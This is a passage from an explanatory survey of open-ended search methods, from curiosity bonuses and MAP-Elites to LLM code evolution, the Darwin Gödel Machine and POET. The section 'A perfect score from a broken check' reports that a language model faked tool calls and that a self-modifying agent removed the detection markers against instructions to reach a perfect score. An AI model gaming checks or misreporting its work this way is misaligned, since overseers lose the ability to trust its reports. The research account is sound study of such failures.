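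where N(s) is the count and β sets the size of the bonus. The hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first.

Counting fails when an agent sees the world through a camera, because two images are almost never identical. Many systems therefore train a second network to predict what the agent will see next, and give the agent a larger bonus when the prediction error is larger. The bonus is small in a familiar corridor, where the predictions are good. The agent has a reason to open an unopened door because the predictions are poor for what lies behind it.

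This scheme fails when part of the environment is random. Suppose a room contains a television, and pressing a button switches it to one of 30 pictures at random. Even a perfect predictor can only give each picture a probability of 1/30. If the bonus is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the picture that appeared, every press earns ln 30, or about 3.4, however often the agent has pressed the button. The corridor's bonus falls towards zero as the agent learns its way around, so the agent earns more by staying at the television and pressing the button. Yuri Burda and colleagues tested this in 2018 by putting a television with random channels in a simulated maze and giving the agent a remote control. The agent learned to reach the goal much more slowly.

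One proposed solution is to predict only the parts of an image that the agent's actions affect. This makes the agent ignore leaves moving in the wind, but it doesn't help with the television, because pressing the button changes the picture.

Burda and colleagues proposed another method the same year, called random network distillation. A fixed network with random parameters turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to produce the same list. The bonus is the second network's error. The correct list for a given image never changes, unlike the next picture on the television, so the second network can learn all 30 pictures and the bonus for them fades. Agents trained with both this bonus and the game's own score averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are very rare, compared with 4,753 for an average human player.

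*BR-NS* (2021) applies the same idea to novelty search, replacing the archive and the distances to neighbours with a learned measure of how familiar a behaviour is. Learned measures still have trouble with a television that keeps showing new pictures that have little in common with earlier ones, because the second network keeps making errors and the agent keeps earning a bonus. Novelty search is vulnerable to irrelevant variety for a similar reason. In Kistemaker and Whiteson's grid, the three useless points let the search keep finding new behaviour that had nothing to do with the goal.

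In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested rewarding the agent for improvement in its predictions instead of for errors. The agent gets a reward for visiting an unfamiliar but regular place while its predictor is learning it. It gets no reward for observing pure noise after the predictor has learned the overall probabilities, because the errors stop shrinking. Improvement is difficult to measure, because the program has to compare errors before and after learning, and when the observations are noisy, a difference may be due to chance.

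## Keeping an archive of good and different solutions

Quality-diversity search looks for the best candidate of each of many kinds. It differs from novelty search, which doesn't select for quality, and from directed search, which discards most candidates that score badly. Each candidate competes only against others of its own kind. If the kinds are heights of walking robots and quality is speed, a slow tall robot stays in the archive until the search finds a faster tall one, however fast the short ones are.

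Sometimes the whole collection is useful. A drug company might want to see how the effectiveness of a molecule varies with its size and production cost. At other times the designer wants only the best result and keeps the rest in case they lead to a better one.

### MAP-Elites

The most popular method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe as follows:

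1. Choose a score, such as speed, and a few features that make up the behaviour space, such as height and energy use.
2. Divide the range of each feature into intervals. Each combination of intervals is one cell of a grid.
3. Generate some random candidates, test them and put each in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep the best.
4. Pick a filled cell at random and make a mutated copy of its occupant.
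5. Measure the copy's score and features. If its cell is empty or it beats the occupant, put it there. Otherwise discard it.
6. Return to step 4 until the time or money runs out.

Step 4 doesn't use the scores, so the worst occupant is as likely to become a parent as the best. The program can't fill the cells one by one, because it chooses a robot's blueprint and must then test the robot to measure how much energy it uses. Some cells may stay empty, either because no such robot is possible or because the search never finds one.

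Suppose a phone company can afford two masts and wants to reach as many of nine towns as possible. Mast A reaches towns 1, 2, 3 and 4, mast B reaches 5, 6, 7 and 8, mast C reaches 1, 2, 5 and 6, and mast D reaches 3, 7 and 9. The score is the number of towns reached, and the only feature is the number of masts, so the grid needs two cells. A mutation adds, removes or swaps a mast.

| Step | Parent | Copy | Towns reached | Result | One-mast cell | Two-mast cell |
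|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | D | 3 | fills a cell | D (3) | empty |
| 1 | D | C and D | 7 | fills a cell | D (3) | C and D (7) |
| 2 | C and D | A and D | 6 | discarded | D (3) | C and D (7) |
| 3 | D | A | 4 | replaces D | A (4) | C and D (7) |
| 4 | A | A and B | 8 | replaces C and D | A (4) | A and B (8) |

A search that kept only its best candidate would get stuck at C and D, because swapping either mast for another lowers the total to six and removing one lowers it further. MAP-Elites finds the best pair by way of mast A alone, which reaches only four towns and would lose to C and D in a direct comparison.

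MAP-Elites also discarded a stepping stone in step 2. The pair A and D was one swap away from the best pair, but it shared a cell with a higher-scoring pair. The grid keeps a stepping stone only if the chosen features put it in a different cell from higher-scoring solutions, so the designer's choice of features matters as much here as in novelty search.

Mouret and Clune use the term "goal switching" for when a mutated copy of one cell's solution takes over another cell. They cite a 2015 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for the cells than a separate search for each cell did. But MAP-Elites needs many evaluations, as Mouret (2018) notes in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. He proposes to reduce the number by using the fact that good solutions tend to have a lot in common even when they behave differently.

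### When an archive provably helps

Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, proved that an archive can help greatly on problems like the one with the masts. In these problems, the task is to choose at most k of n items. Adding an item never lowers the score, but it raises the score less for a large set than for a small one, just as a new mast reaches fewer new towns when others already cover the area.

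They compared MAP-Elites, using the number of items as the feature, with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that had the same population size and the same mutations. The only difference was that a new candidate competed with the whole population in the ordinary algorithm, but only with the occupant of its own cell in MAP-Elites.

MAP-Elites reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible score in expected polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. No polynomial-time method can guarantee more. The ordinary algorithm needs exponential time to reach even about half the best score on at least one problem of this type.

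The reason is fairly simple. Let OPT be the best possible score with k items and fᵢ the score of the occupant of the cell for i items. Adding all the items of the best set to that occupant would bring its score to at least OPT. Since there are only k of them, at least one must close 1/k of the gap by itself:

$$f_{i+1} \ge f_i + \frac{\mathrm{OPT} - f_i}{k}$$

Each such addition leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k additions to the empty set, the fraction left is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which is always below 1/e.

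Each of these additions takes at most emn trials on average. With m cells, the search picks the right parent with probability 1/m. If a mutation adds or removes each item with probability 1/n, it makes exactly the right change with probability at least 1/(en). Replacing an occupant can only raise the score of its cell, so the search never loses this progress. An ordinary algorithm may lose it, because small sets score badly and larger ones can replace them in the population.

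Qian and colleagues found a similar gap for set cover, where each given set has a weight and the task is to choose sets that cover all m elements with the lowest total weight. MAP-Elites gets within a factor of ln m + 1 of the lowest total weight in expected polynomial time, but on some instances the ordinary algorithm needs exponential time to get below a factor of 2ᵐ⁺¹/m. With 20 elements, those factors are about 4 and about 105,000.

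These are worst cases for the ordinary algorithm, and the feature suits the problem perfectly because good large sets can be built by adding to good small ones. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023) gives a comparable guarantee for finding the network of least total weight that connects a set of points. Its feature is the number of separate pieces in the network, a choice that again reflects knowledge of how to build a solution.

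An archive does not help in Dawkins's weasel program. Suppose MAP-Elites had a cell for each possible number of correct letters, from 0 to 28. Once all but the last cell were full, it would choose the best string as a parent only once in 28 tries on average. Most tries would be wasted on strings further from the target. When the score is already a reliable guide, the program does better to keep mutating the best string.

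### Returning to where the search left off

The problem of lost stepping stones also occurs in reinforcement learning. An agent that explores by taking random actions must first return to the edge of what it has explored, and the random actions make returning harder. If the route back takes 100 actions and each has a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one, the agent has only about a 0.6% chance of completing the route with no replacements. A curiosity bonus may not help, because it can fade along a corridor before the agent has explored what lies beyond.

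*Go-Explore* (2019) deals with this by keeping an archive of game states. The program groups similar states into cells and stores a way to return to each. It picks a cell, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. Because a video game is a simulation, the program can return by reloading a saved state. Once it has found a high-scoring run, it trains a network by imitation to play that way reliably without reloading.

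Agents with the curiosity bonus of Burda and colleagues had averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore scored over 43,000 without any special knowledge of the game, almost four times the previous record. With extra information supplied by people, it averaged over 650,000. It was also the first algorithm to score above zero on Pitfall, another game with rare rewards, but only with such information.

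This method relies heavily on saving and reloading positions. A robot in a real building can't reload an earlier position, so it would need a controller that can reliably retrace its steps.

### Language models that write the variations

Random changes to a computer program usually break it, which long made it hard to evolve anything but short programs. A language model can read a program and suggest a sensible change. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which is built on this idea. A model proposed programs, and an evaluator ran and scored them. FunSearch beat the best known results on several important problems. It evolved a single function of up to about 20 lines and used millions of samples from a small model.

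Its successor AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files, with hundreds of lines, from thousands of samples. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain, the user supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and a function that scores any changed version. The system then repeats a short loop:

1. Draw a parent program and a few other programs, called inspirations, from a database.
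2. Put them in a prompt together with their scores.
3. Have a language model write changes to the parent.
4. Run and score the changed program.
5. Store it in the database with its score.

AlphaEvolve's database combines ideas from MAP-Elites with islands, which are populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, after 15 mutations to the program. The best previous method for this setting, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also wrote a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

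In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and in most cases it rediscovered the best known solution. It has been generally available to Google Cloud customers since July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes uses ranging from physics to electricity grids.

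Only AlphaEvolve's archive and its choice of parent programs are open-ended. The evaluator is fixed and directly measures what the user wants, such as fewer multiplications. AlphaEvolve is therefore mostly a directed search, though it stores more than its current best program. To find out whether the open-ended parts are worth including, researchers have to remove them and keep everything else the same.

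### What happens when researchers remove the archive

Novikov and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve with a version that had no archive and gave the model the same initial program every time. Over the same compute budget, the full system did clearly better on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the archive, because the restricted version also can't build on its own earlier work, which even the simplest directed search can do.

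*CodeEvolve* (2025) compared an open-source system with plain evolution and intermediate versions. On packing 26 circles into a square, plain evolution needed more than twice as many evaluations as the full system to reach the same result. With 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve. In further tests, the MAP-Elites grid and the way the islands exchange programs were key to performance. These tests used a fairly small model with 30 billion parameters.

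*DeltaEvolve* (2026) tested the directed part of an AlphaEvolve-style search by comparing the standard version with two variants. Removing the scores from the prompt while keeping the best earlier programs made little difference. When the prompt instead contained randomly chosen earlier programs with their scores, performance collapsed. The evaluator seems to guide the model mainly by determining which programs appear in the prompt.

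The hardest test for archives is in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), which compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system that selects parents and rejects programs too similar to earlier ones. Random sampling asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch, puts a random selection of the programs that ran successfully into the next prompt, and repeats this for a few rounds. Neither of these simpler methods uses scores to choose what goes into the prompt.

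Each method had $20 per problem, the same prompt and models from the same family. Here are the results for five of the nine problems, with AlphaEvolve's for reference. AlphaEvolve's budget was unknown but probably much larger.

| Problem | Better result | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the radii of 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
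| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and random sampling did so on four. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, each simple method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

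On the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three methods had each improved the result only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. Expert hints in the prompt also mattered, since ShinkaEvolve found its published circle packing in all three runs with them but in only one of three without them.

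They conclude that the choice of search space, domain knowledge and evaluation matters more than the search algorithm, and that current systems are open-ended only in a limited sense because people still make those choices. The evidence supports this well for budgets of this size. But ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, and on the kissing number problem, $20 of search fell far short of what a larger effort has achieved. The experiment also compared complete systems, so the archive might have helped while something else, such as ShinkaEvolve's use of cheaper models for some of its changes, made the results worse.

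The success of sequential sampling is also hard to reconcile with the collapse that *DeltaEvolve* reports, since the prompt contained randomly chosen programs in both cases. The results may differ because sequential sampling draws only on the latest batch, while the variant in *DeltaEvolve* drew on the entire history, including its weak early programs. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 such searches, using four systems on 16 tasks with 100 iterations per run. The line of descent from the initial program to the final best one had a median of only six steps on mathematical tasks and four on programming tasks. Most iterations went into branches that contributed nothing to the result. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines the search had deleted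 earlier.

Short lines of descent leave less room for stepping stones. The Skull image in Picbreeder took 74 generations to evolve, though a language model can change far more in one step than a mutation can. Wasted branches are a weaker objection, because nobody can tell in advance which branches will matter. But reintroducing deleted code is hard to defend as exploration, and an archive doesn't prevent it if the program has no record of what it has already tried.

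Pelleriti and colleagues also scored the programming solutions on hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted to the public score on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's changes raised its hidden rating by 1,606 points, while ShinkaEvolve's changes lowered its hidden rating by 1,610 even though its public score rose. Storing many programs does not protect against a flawed evaluator if the same evaluator ranks all of them.

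### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the systems described so far, the search program itself stays the same. In the 2000s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical alternative, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will improve it. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test and added an archive.

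Their candidates are coding agents. Each consists of a language model, which never changes, and a body of Python code that gives the model its instructions and tools. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them completely. Each iteration works like this:

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Have a separate language model read the records of a task the parent failed and propose one general improvement.
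3. Have the parent make that change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more, and test the strongest agents on a further 140.
5. Add the new agent to the archive if it works, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Improving an agent's code is itself a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving itself. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children becomes a parent with a probability proportional to

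$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

The first factor favours good agents and the second favours agents the search has rarely used. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children has a weight of about 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be chosen.

The second factor, which Zhang and colleagues call a novelty bonus, doesn't measure whether an agent behaves differently from others. The archive keeps every working agent, without a behaviour space or cells. Keeping them all avoids the mistake that occurred with masts A and D in MAP-Elites, and it is practical because a run produces only 80 agents.

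In 80 iterations, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. On the full version of Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents learned to replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting all of it, to make several attempts at a task, and to use another model to choose the best attempt.

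Zhang and colleagues also ran three restricted versions. The Polyglot scores in this comparison come from a subset of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always continues from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always continues from the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

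The last version barely improved, because one bad change held back everything after it. But it is a weak baseline, since few people would design a search that can't go back. The version that always continues from the best agent is a better test of whether weaker ancestors are useful. The archive's advantage over that version is about 10 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 8 on the Polyglot subset, compared with 27 and 24 over the last version.

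The winning line of descent gives more direct evidence for stepping stones. Two of the final agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that always continued from the best agent would probably have abandoned them. However, scores on a few dozen tasks are noisy, so one or both may have been no worse than their parents.

Noise also affects the comparison between versions. The eight-point difference on the Polyglot subset amounts to four tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, agents had to pass 40% of the first 60 tasks to go on to the larger test, so the score of 39.7% probably comes from about 60 tasks. That would give it a margin of error of roughly ±12 points. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result was fairly stable. Repeated runs of the version that always continues from the best would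 show whether the advantage is real.

The versions ran for the same number of iterations but had different budgets. A full run on SWE-bench Verified took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions without an archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stalls. That is fair if the cheaper one has stalled. But $22,000 would pay for two of the cheaper runs, so it would be more suitable to compare the full run with the better of two cheaper ones.

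The model that proposed improvements could also read the hidden tests for tasks that an agent had failed. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign that agents had memorised solutions. Tests on new material partly support this conclusion. The agent evolved on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. With a newer language model, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. But with two other models, the agent evolved on Polyglot scored little more than one percentage point above the first agent.

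SWE-bench Verified is no longer a useful benchmark. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that, according to a February 2026 statement by OpenAI, models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The 50% score is therefore hard to interpret, but the comparison between versions is less affected because they all used the same language model and drew on the same tasks.

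### A perfect score from a broken check

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to reduce faked tool use. In very long conversations, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool, and even made up the results, without running anything. To detect this, they had the agent's code insert special markers whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool call. To get the maximum score of 2.0, an agent had to complete three tasks with no detected imitations and real tool use throughout.

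In 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67 by honest means, such as deleting made-up tool results from the text. Another reached 2.0 after only two changes to the original code. It had removed the markers used by the check, despite instructions not to change them, so the check could not detect the tool results that the model still made up.

Zhang and colleagues hid the check's code from the agents, and this kind of hacking happened more often when they did not. Hiding the code still did not prevent hacking, because the agents were free to edit the separate code that produced the check's evidence, even though the check itself was fixed.

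It is unclear whether the agent removed the markers in order to cheat. A comment in the changed code describes the edit as a switch to a more structured format, which is a common programming change. The search would reward an accidental break in the check just as much as a deliberate one. The archive makes the damage easier to trace because it stores every change in the line of descent, so people can read the one that raised the score. But it also keeps the hacked agent available as a parent unless someone removes it.

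### Successors

Several later systems change a part that Zhang and colleagues had left fixed or simple. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform as a group. Suppose one agent solves 40% of its tasks but its descendants average 30%, while another solves 35% and its descendants average 45%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour the second. Its criterion comes close to the measure of a candidate's prospects that Kistemaker and Whiteson wanted for a behaviour space. A search that keeps its family tree can estimate an agent's prospects once the agent has enough descendants.

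Live-SWE-agent, which the same survey covers, skips the long search beforehand and lets an agent build and change its own tools while it works on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that hyperagents can also rewrite the procedure by which they modify themselves, and that they have improved in several domains. An agent that can rewrite more of the process has more ways to break a check, as happened when the markers were removed.

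It is still unclear whether any of this leads to improvement that speeds itself up. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) find that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that studies have not yet established reliable acceleration. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, reports seeing self-modifications pass benchmarks and then fail in real use.

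The costs differ enough that they should affect which experiment a designer runs first. A ShinkaEvolve run of 150 generations on circle packing costs about $12, and Gideoni and colleagues spent a little over $70 per problem to compare it with both simple methods. Testing a single coding agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost Zhang and colleagues about $350. When evaluations are that expensive, a designer can run a pilot on a cheaper version of the task. The pilot should include plain sampling and a search that always continues from the best solution so far. The winners then need fresh tests, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky candidates. When Gideoni and colleagues evolved procedures for answering mathematics questions, the selected ones lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on new questions and did worse than a majority vote among several answers.

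## Letting the search produce its own problems

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote their own code, but people had written every task they practised on. An agent learns less and less from a fixed set of tasks as it improves. Many training methods for language models make several attempts at a problem and reward each attempt for beating the average of its group, so they learn nothing when all the attempts succeed or all of them fail. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, eight attempts include at least one success and one failure with probability

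$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is above 99% when p is 0.5, but only about 8% when p is 0.99 or 0.01. The useful problems are therefore near the edge of the agent's ability, and they change as it improves. People can keep writing harder ones, but they would have to know which problems prepare an agent for which others. Alternatively, a search can generate problems alongside the agents that solve them.

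### Obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers

Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley introduced an early version, minimal criterion coevolution, in 2017. It evolves a population of mazes and a population of networks that steer through them. A maze can reproduce only if at least one network solves it, and a network can reproduce only if it solves at least one maze. The mazes grow more complex over a run, although nothing rewards complexity.

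Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, point out two weaknesses in the maze program. A network gains nothing by solving a maze better, and the program throws away any maze that no current network can solve, even if a little training would make it solvable. POET instead trains a simulated two-legged walker on each of its two-dimensional obstacle courses. A walker earns reward for moving forward, loses a little for tilting and for effort, and loses 100 points if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

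1. Start with one flat course and an untrained walker.
2. Train every walker on its own course.
3. At intervals, take the courses whose walkers score at least 200 and make mutated copies, with wider gaps, higher stumps or rougher ground, for example.
4. Try out each new course with the walker from its parent course. Discard it if the walker scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy).
5. Add the new courses that differ most from earlier ones, and retire the oldest when there are more than 20.
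6. At intervals, test every walker on every other course, both as it is and after one more step of training. If it does better than the course's own walker, a copy of it takes over.
7. Return to step 2.

The transfers in step 6 can help a walker that is stuck. In one run, the walker on a flat course moved in a crouch, which worked well enough there. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred the upright walker back to the flat course. After 3,000 more iterations it scored 349, while the original crouching walker reached 309 with the same amount of training. Few designers would have guessed that training on stumps would help a walker do better on flat ground.

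### What the comparison with direct training shows

Wang and colleagues took five difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each, using the same training algorithm and making five attempts per course. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the required 230. The walkers typically learned to move forward and then stop in front of an obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. The reward was deceptive because walkers had to fall many times before they could learn to score higher.

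A second control started the walker on flat ground. Each time the walker scored 200, the course became slightly harder, with obstacles closer to those of the target course. This often worked for the easiest group of targets but consistently failed for the harder ones.

All the targets were courses that POET had already solved, so POET could not fail this test. The comparison therefore has the same weaknesses as Woolley and Stanley's experiment with Picbreeder images. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET is not guaranteed to reach any particular course.

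The training budget also favours POET, because the second control got only as many steps as POET had used on the line of courses leading to the target. A full POET run trained up to 20 walkers for up to 25,200 iterations, or about half a million steps in total. That is a lot of computation for one course, but reasonable for someone who wants many.

The controls do show that this training algorithm, with this reward, could not solve these courses alone or with a simple schedule of increasing difficulty. Comparing POET with and without transfers gives better evidence for it, because both versions made up their own courses and nobody picked targets. With transfers, about half of nearly 19,000 replacement attempts per run succeeded. Without them, POET solved no courses at the hardest of three levels, where the gaps are at least twice as wide as in a standard benchmark and the ground is at least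 4.5 times as rough.

### Running out of obstacles

The original POET stops finding new challenges after about 20,000 iterations, because it describes each course with a handful of numbers and runs out of useful combinations. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaces those numbers with a CPPN, the kind of network that generated the Picbreeder images. The network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there, so it can produce almost any landscape.

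This made it harder to judge whether a course was new, because there was no longer a list of obstacles to compare. Enhanced POET instead compares how walkers rank on each course. It tests all current and archived walkers on a course, treats very low scores as equal and very high ones as equal, and converts the results to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. For example, three walkers might have ranks of (0.5, 0, −0.5) on flat ground, where the third wastes energy by lifting its leg. On high stumps, lifting the leg helps, so the ranks become (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The distance between the two courses is √2, or about 1.41. A slightly bumpier course that produces the same ranks as flat ground is at distance zero from it, however different it looks.

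On the original courses, this measure needed about 82% more training than the handwritten one to reach the same variety and difficulty, but it doesn't require knowing what a course contains. With the new landscapes, Enhanced POET was still creating and solving new kinds of course after 60,000 iterations, although it slowed slightly after 30,000 as the courses got harder. A second training algorithm also failed on most of the later courses when the researchers tried it on them directly.

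The designer still fixes the walker's body, the reward for walking and the two-dimensional world. Wang and colleagues expect even the enhanced version to eventually run out of courses that the walker can physically cross.

### Three ways to reward a task

Step 4 of POET applies a minimal criterion to tasks, as novelty search can to behaviours, so it does not rank the tasks it accepts. Two other rewards do. Learning progress is the improvement in the agent's score on a task as it practises. Regret is the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own. If sₜ(τ) is the agent's score on task τ at time t, Δ is the length of a practice session and s*(τ) is the best achievable score, then

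$$\text{progress} = s_{t+\Delta}(\tau) - s_t(\tau) \qquad\qquad \text{regret} = s^*(\tau) - s_t(\tau)$$

Suppose a walker can score from 0 to 100 on each of three courses, and the minimal criterion accepts scores from 20 to 80.

| Course | Score now | Score after practice | Best achievable | Minimal criterion | Learning progress | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep mud | 50 | 52 | 55 | accept | 2 | 5 |
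| Low stumps | 10 | 30 | 45 | reject | 20 | 35 |
| Wide gap | 5 | 5 | 95 | reject | 0 | 90 |

The minimal criterion accepts only the mud, where the walker has almost nothing left to learn. Learning progress ranks the stumps first and the gap last, while regret ranks the gap first and the mud last. The stumps are clearly the best choice for the next practice session. But learning progress would never select the gap, even though crossing it may be the most valuable skill, and a walker that had learned to jump elsewhere might cross it at once.

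The minimal criterion takes the least computation to apply, because it needs only a quick test. Measuring learning progress requires some practice on every candidate task, and noise is as much of a problem as it is for Schmidhuber's curiosity reward. Calculating regret requires the best achievable score, which is usually unknown. In 2020, Michael Dennis and colleagues trained a second agent and used its score in place of the best achievable one. If the second agent can't cross the gap either, the estimated regret falls to about zero, and the generator gets almost no reward for proposing it. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a version for language models, which compares a model's score on a problem with and without a hint.

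Minimal criteria, learning progress and regret are all better than rewarding a generator only for making the agent fail, because an impossible task would earn the highest reward. An impossible task doesn't meet the minimal criterion, and its learning progress and regret are both zero.

### Competition as a source of tasks

Opponents can also supply new tasks. Whenever one player finds a better strategy, the other has a new problem to solve, so no separate generator is needed. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, tested this at OpenAI with a simulated game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of each game. After that, the hiders get +1 at each moment when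 all of them are hidden and −1 when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite, and neither side is rewarded for touching boxes.

At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters from boxes and lock the boxes in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. The hiders needed only 10 million more to respond by locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage.

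After 380 million games in total, however, the seekers discovered "box surfing". The simulator lets an agent push itself along whether or not it is standing on the ground. A seeker can therefore use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, grab it and ride it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

OpenAI's blog post about the project describes other exploits of the physics engine. Some hiders used the way objects collide to get rid of the ramps, and some seekers launched themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. These strategies are ingenious in the simulated world but worthless to someone who wants to train a real robot, so whether they are failures depends on the ideal objective. Competition gives each side a strong incentive to find such gaps in the rules, but it closes them only when the other side happens to find a defence.

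Arms races can stall when the environment allows no new strategies. When Baker and colleagues made the environment less random, fewer of the six stages appeared, and hiders sometimes learned simpler strategies. An arms race can also stall when one side becomes so strong that the other loses whatever it does and therefore has nothing to learn from.

They can also cycle. Suppose two programs play rock-paper-scissors, and each trains only against the other's latest strategy. If one plays rock, the other learns paper, the first then learns scissors, and the second goes back to rock. Each program keeps beating its latest opponent, but neither gets better. One remedy is to keep an archive of earlier opponents and train against a mixture of them. If the mixture contains rock, paper and scissors equally often, no move has an advantage, so the reason to cycle disappears. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program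 for the video game StarCraft II, trained against a league of past versions to avoid such cycles.

The scores of a competition don't show whether it has stalled, is cycling or is still progressing, because one team's gain is the other's loss. Baker and colleagues therefore tested the agents separately on tasks such as navigation and construction. Agents trained on hide-and-seek learned faster or did better on several of these tasks than agents trained from scratch, but the differences were not large. The researchers suspect the agents' skills are entangled and hard to adapt, much as Kumar and colleagues found in networks trained to draw a skull.

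In OpenAI's hide-and-seek, only the opponents change. The researchers chose the objects, the physics and the reward, so every problem an agent faces will involve at least one of them.

### Judging which tasks are interesting

A generator can produce endless tasks that an agent can learn but nobody cares about. For example, a walker might learn to clear stumps 30 centimetres high, then 31, then 32. *OMNI* (2023) proposes asking a language model which of the learnable tasks are also interesting. "Interesting" is very hard to define in a formula, but a model trained on vast amounts of human writing may have picked up a usable sense of it.

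*OMNI* is a way of choosing among tasks. In its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), language models also write the tasks, including the code for each environment. The task generator's prompt includes only a small batch of related earlier tasks, because the whole archive won't fit. After the generator writes a new task, the system retrieves the most similar ones from the archive, and a model judges whether the new task is novel, surprising or worthwhile enough to keep. The paper compares this to a researcher who gets an idea from a few articles and then checks the literature to see whether it is new.

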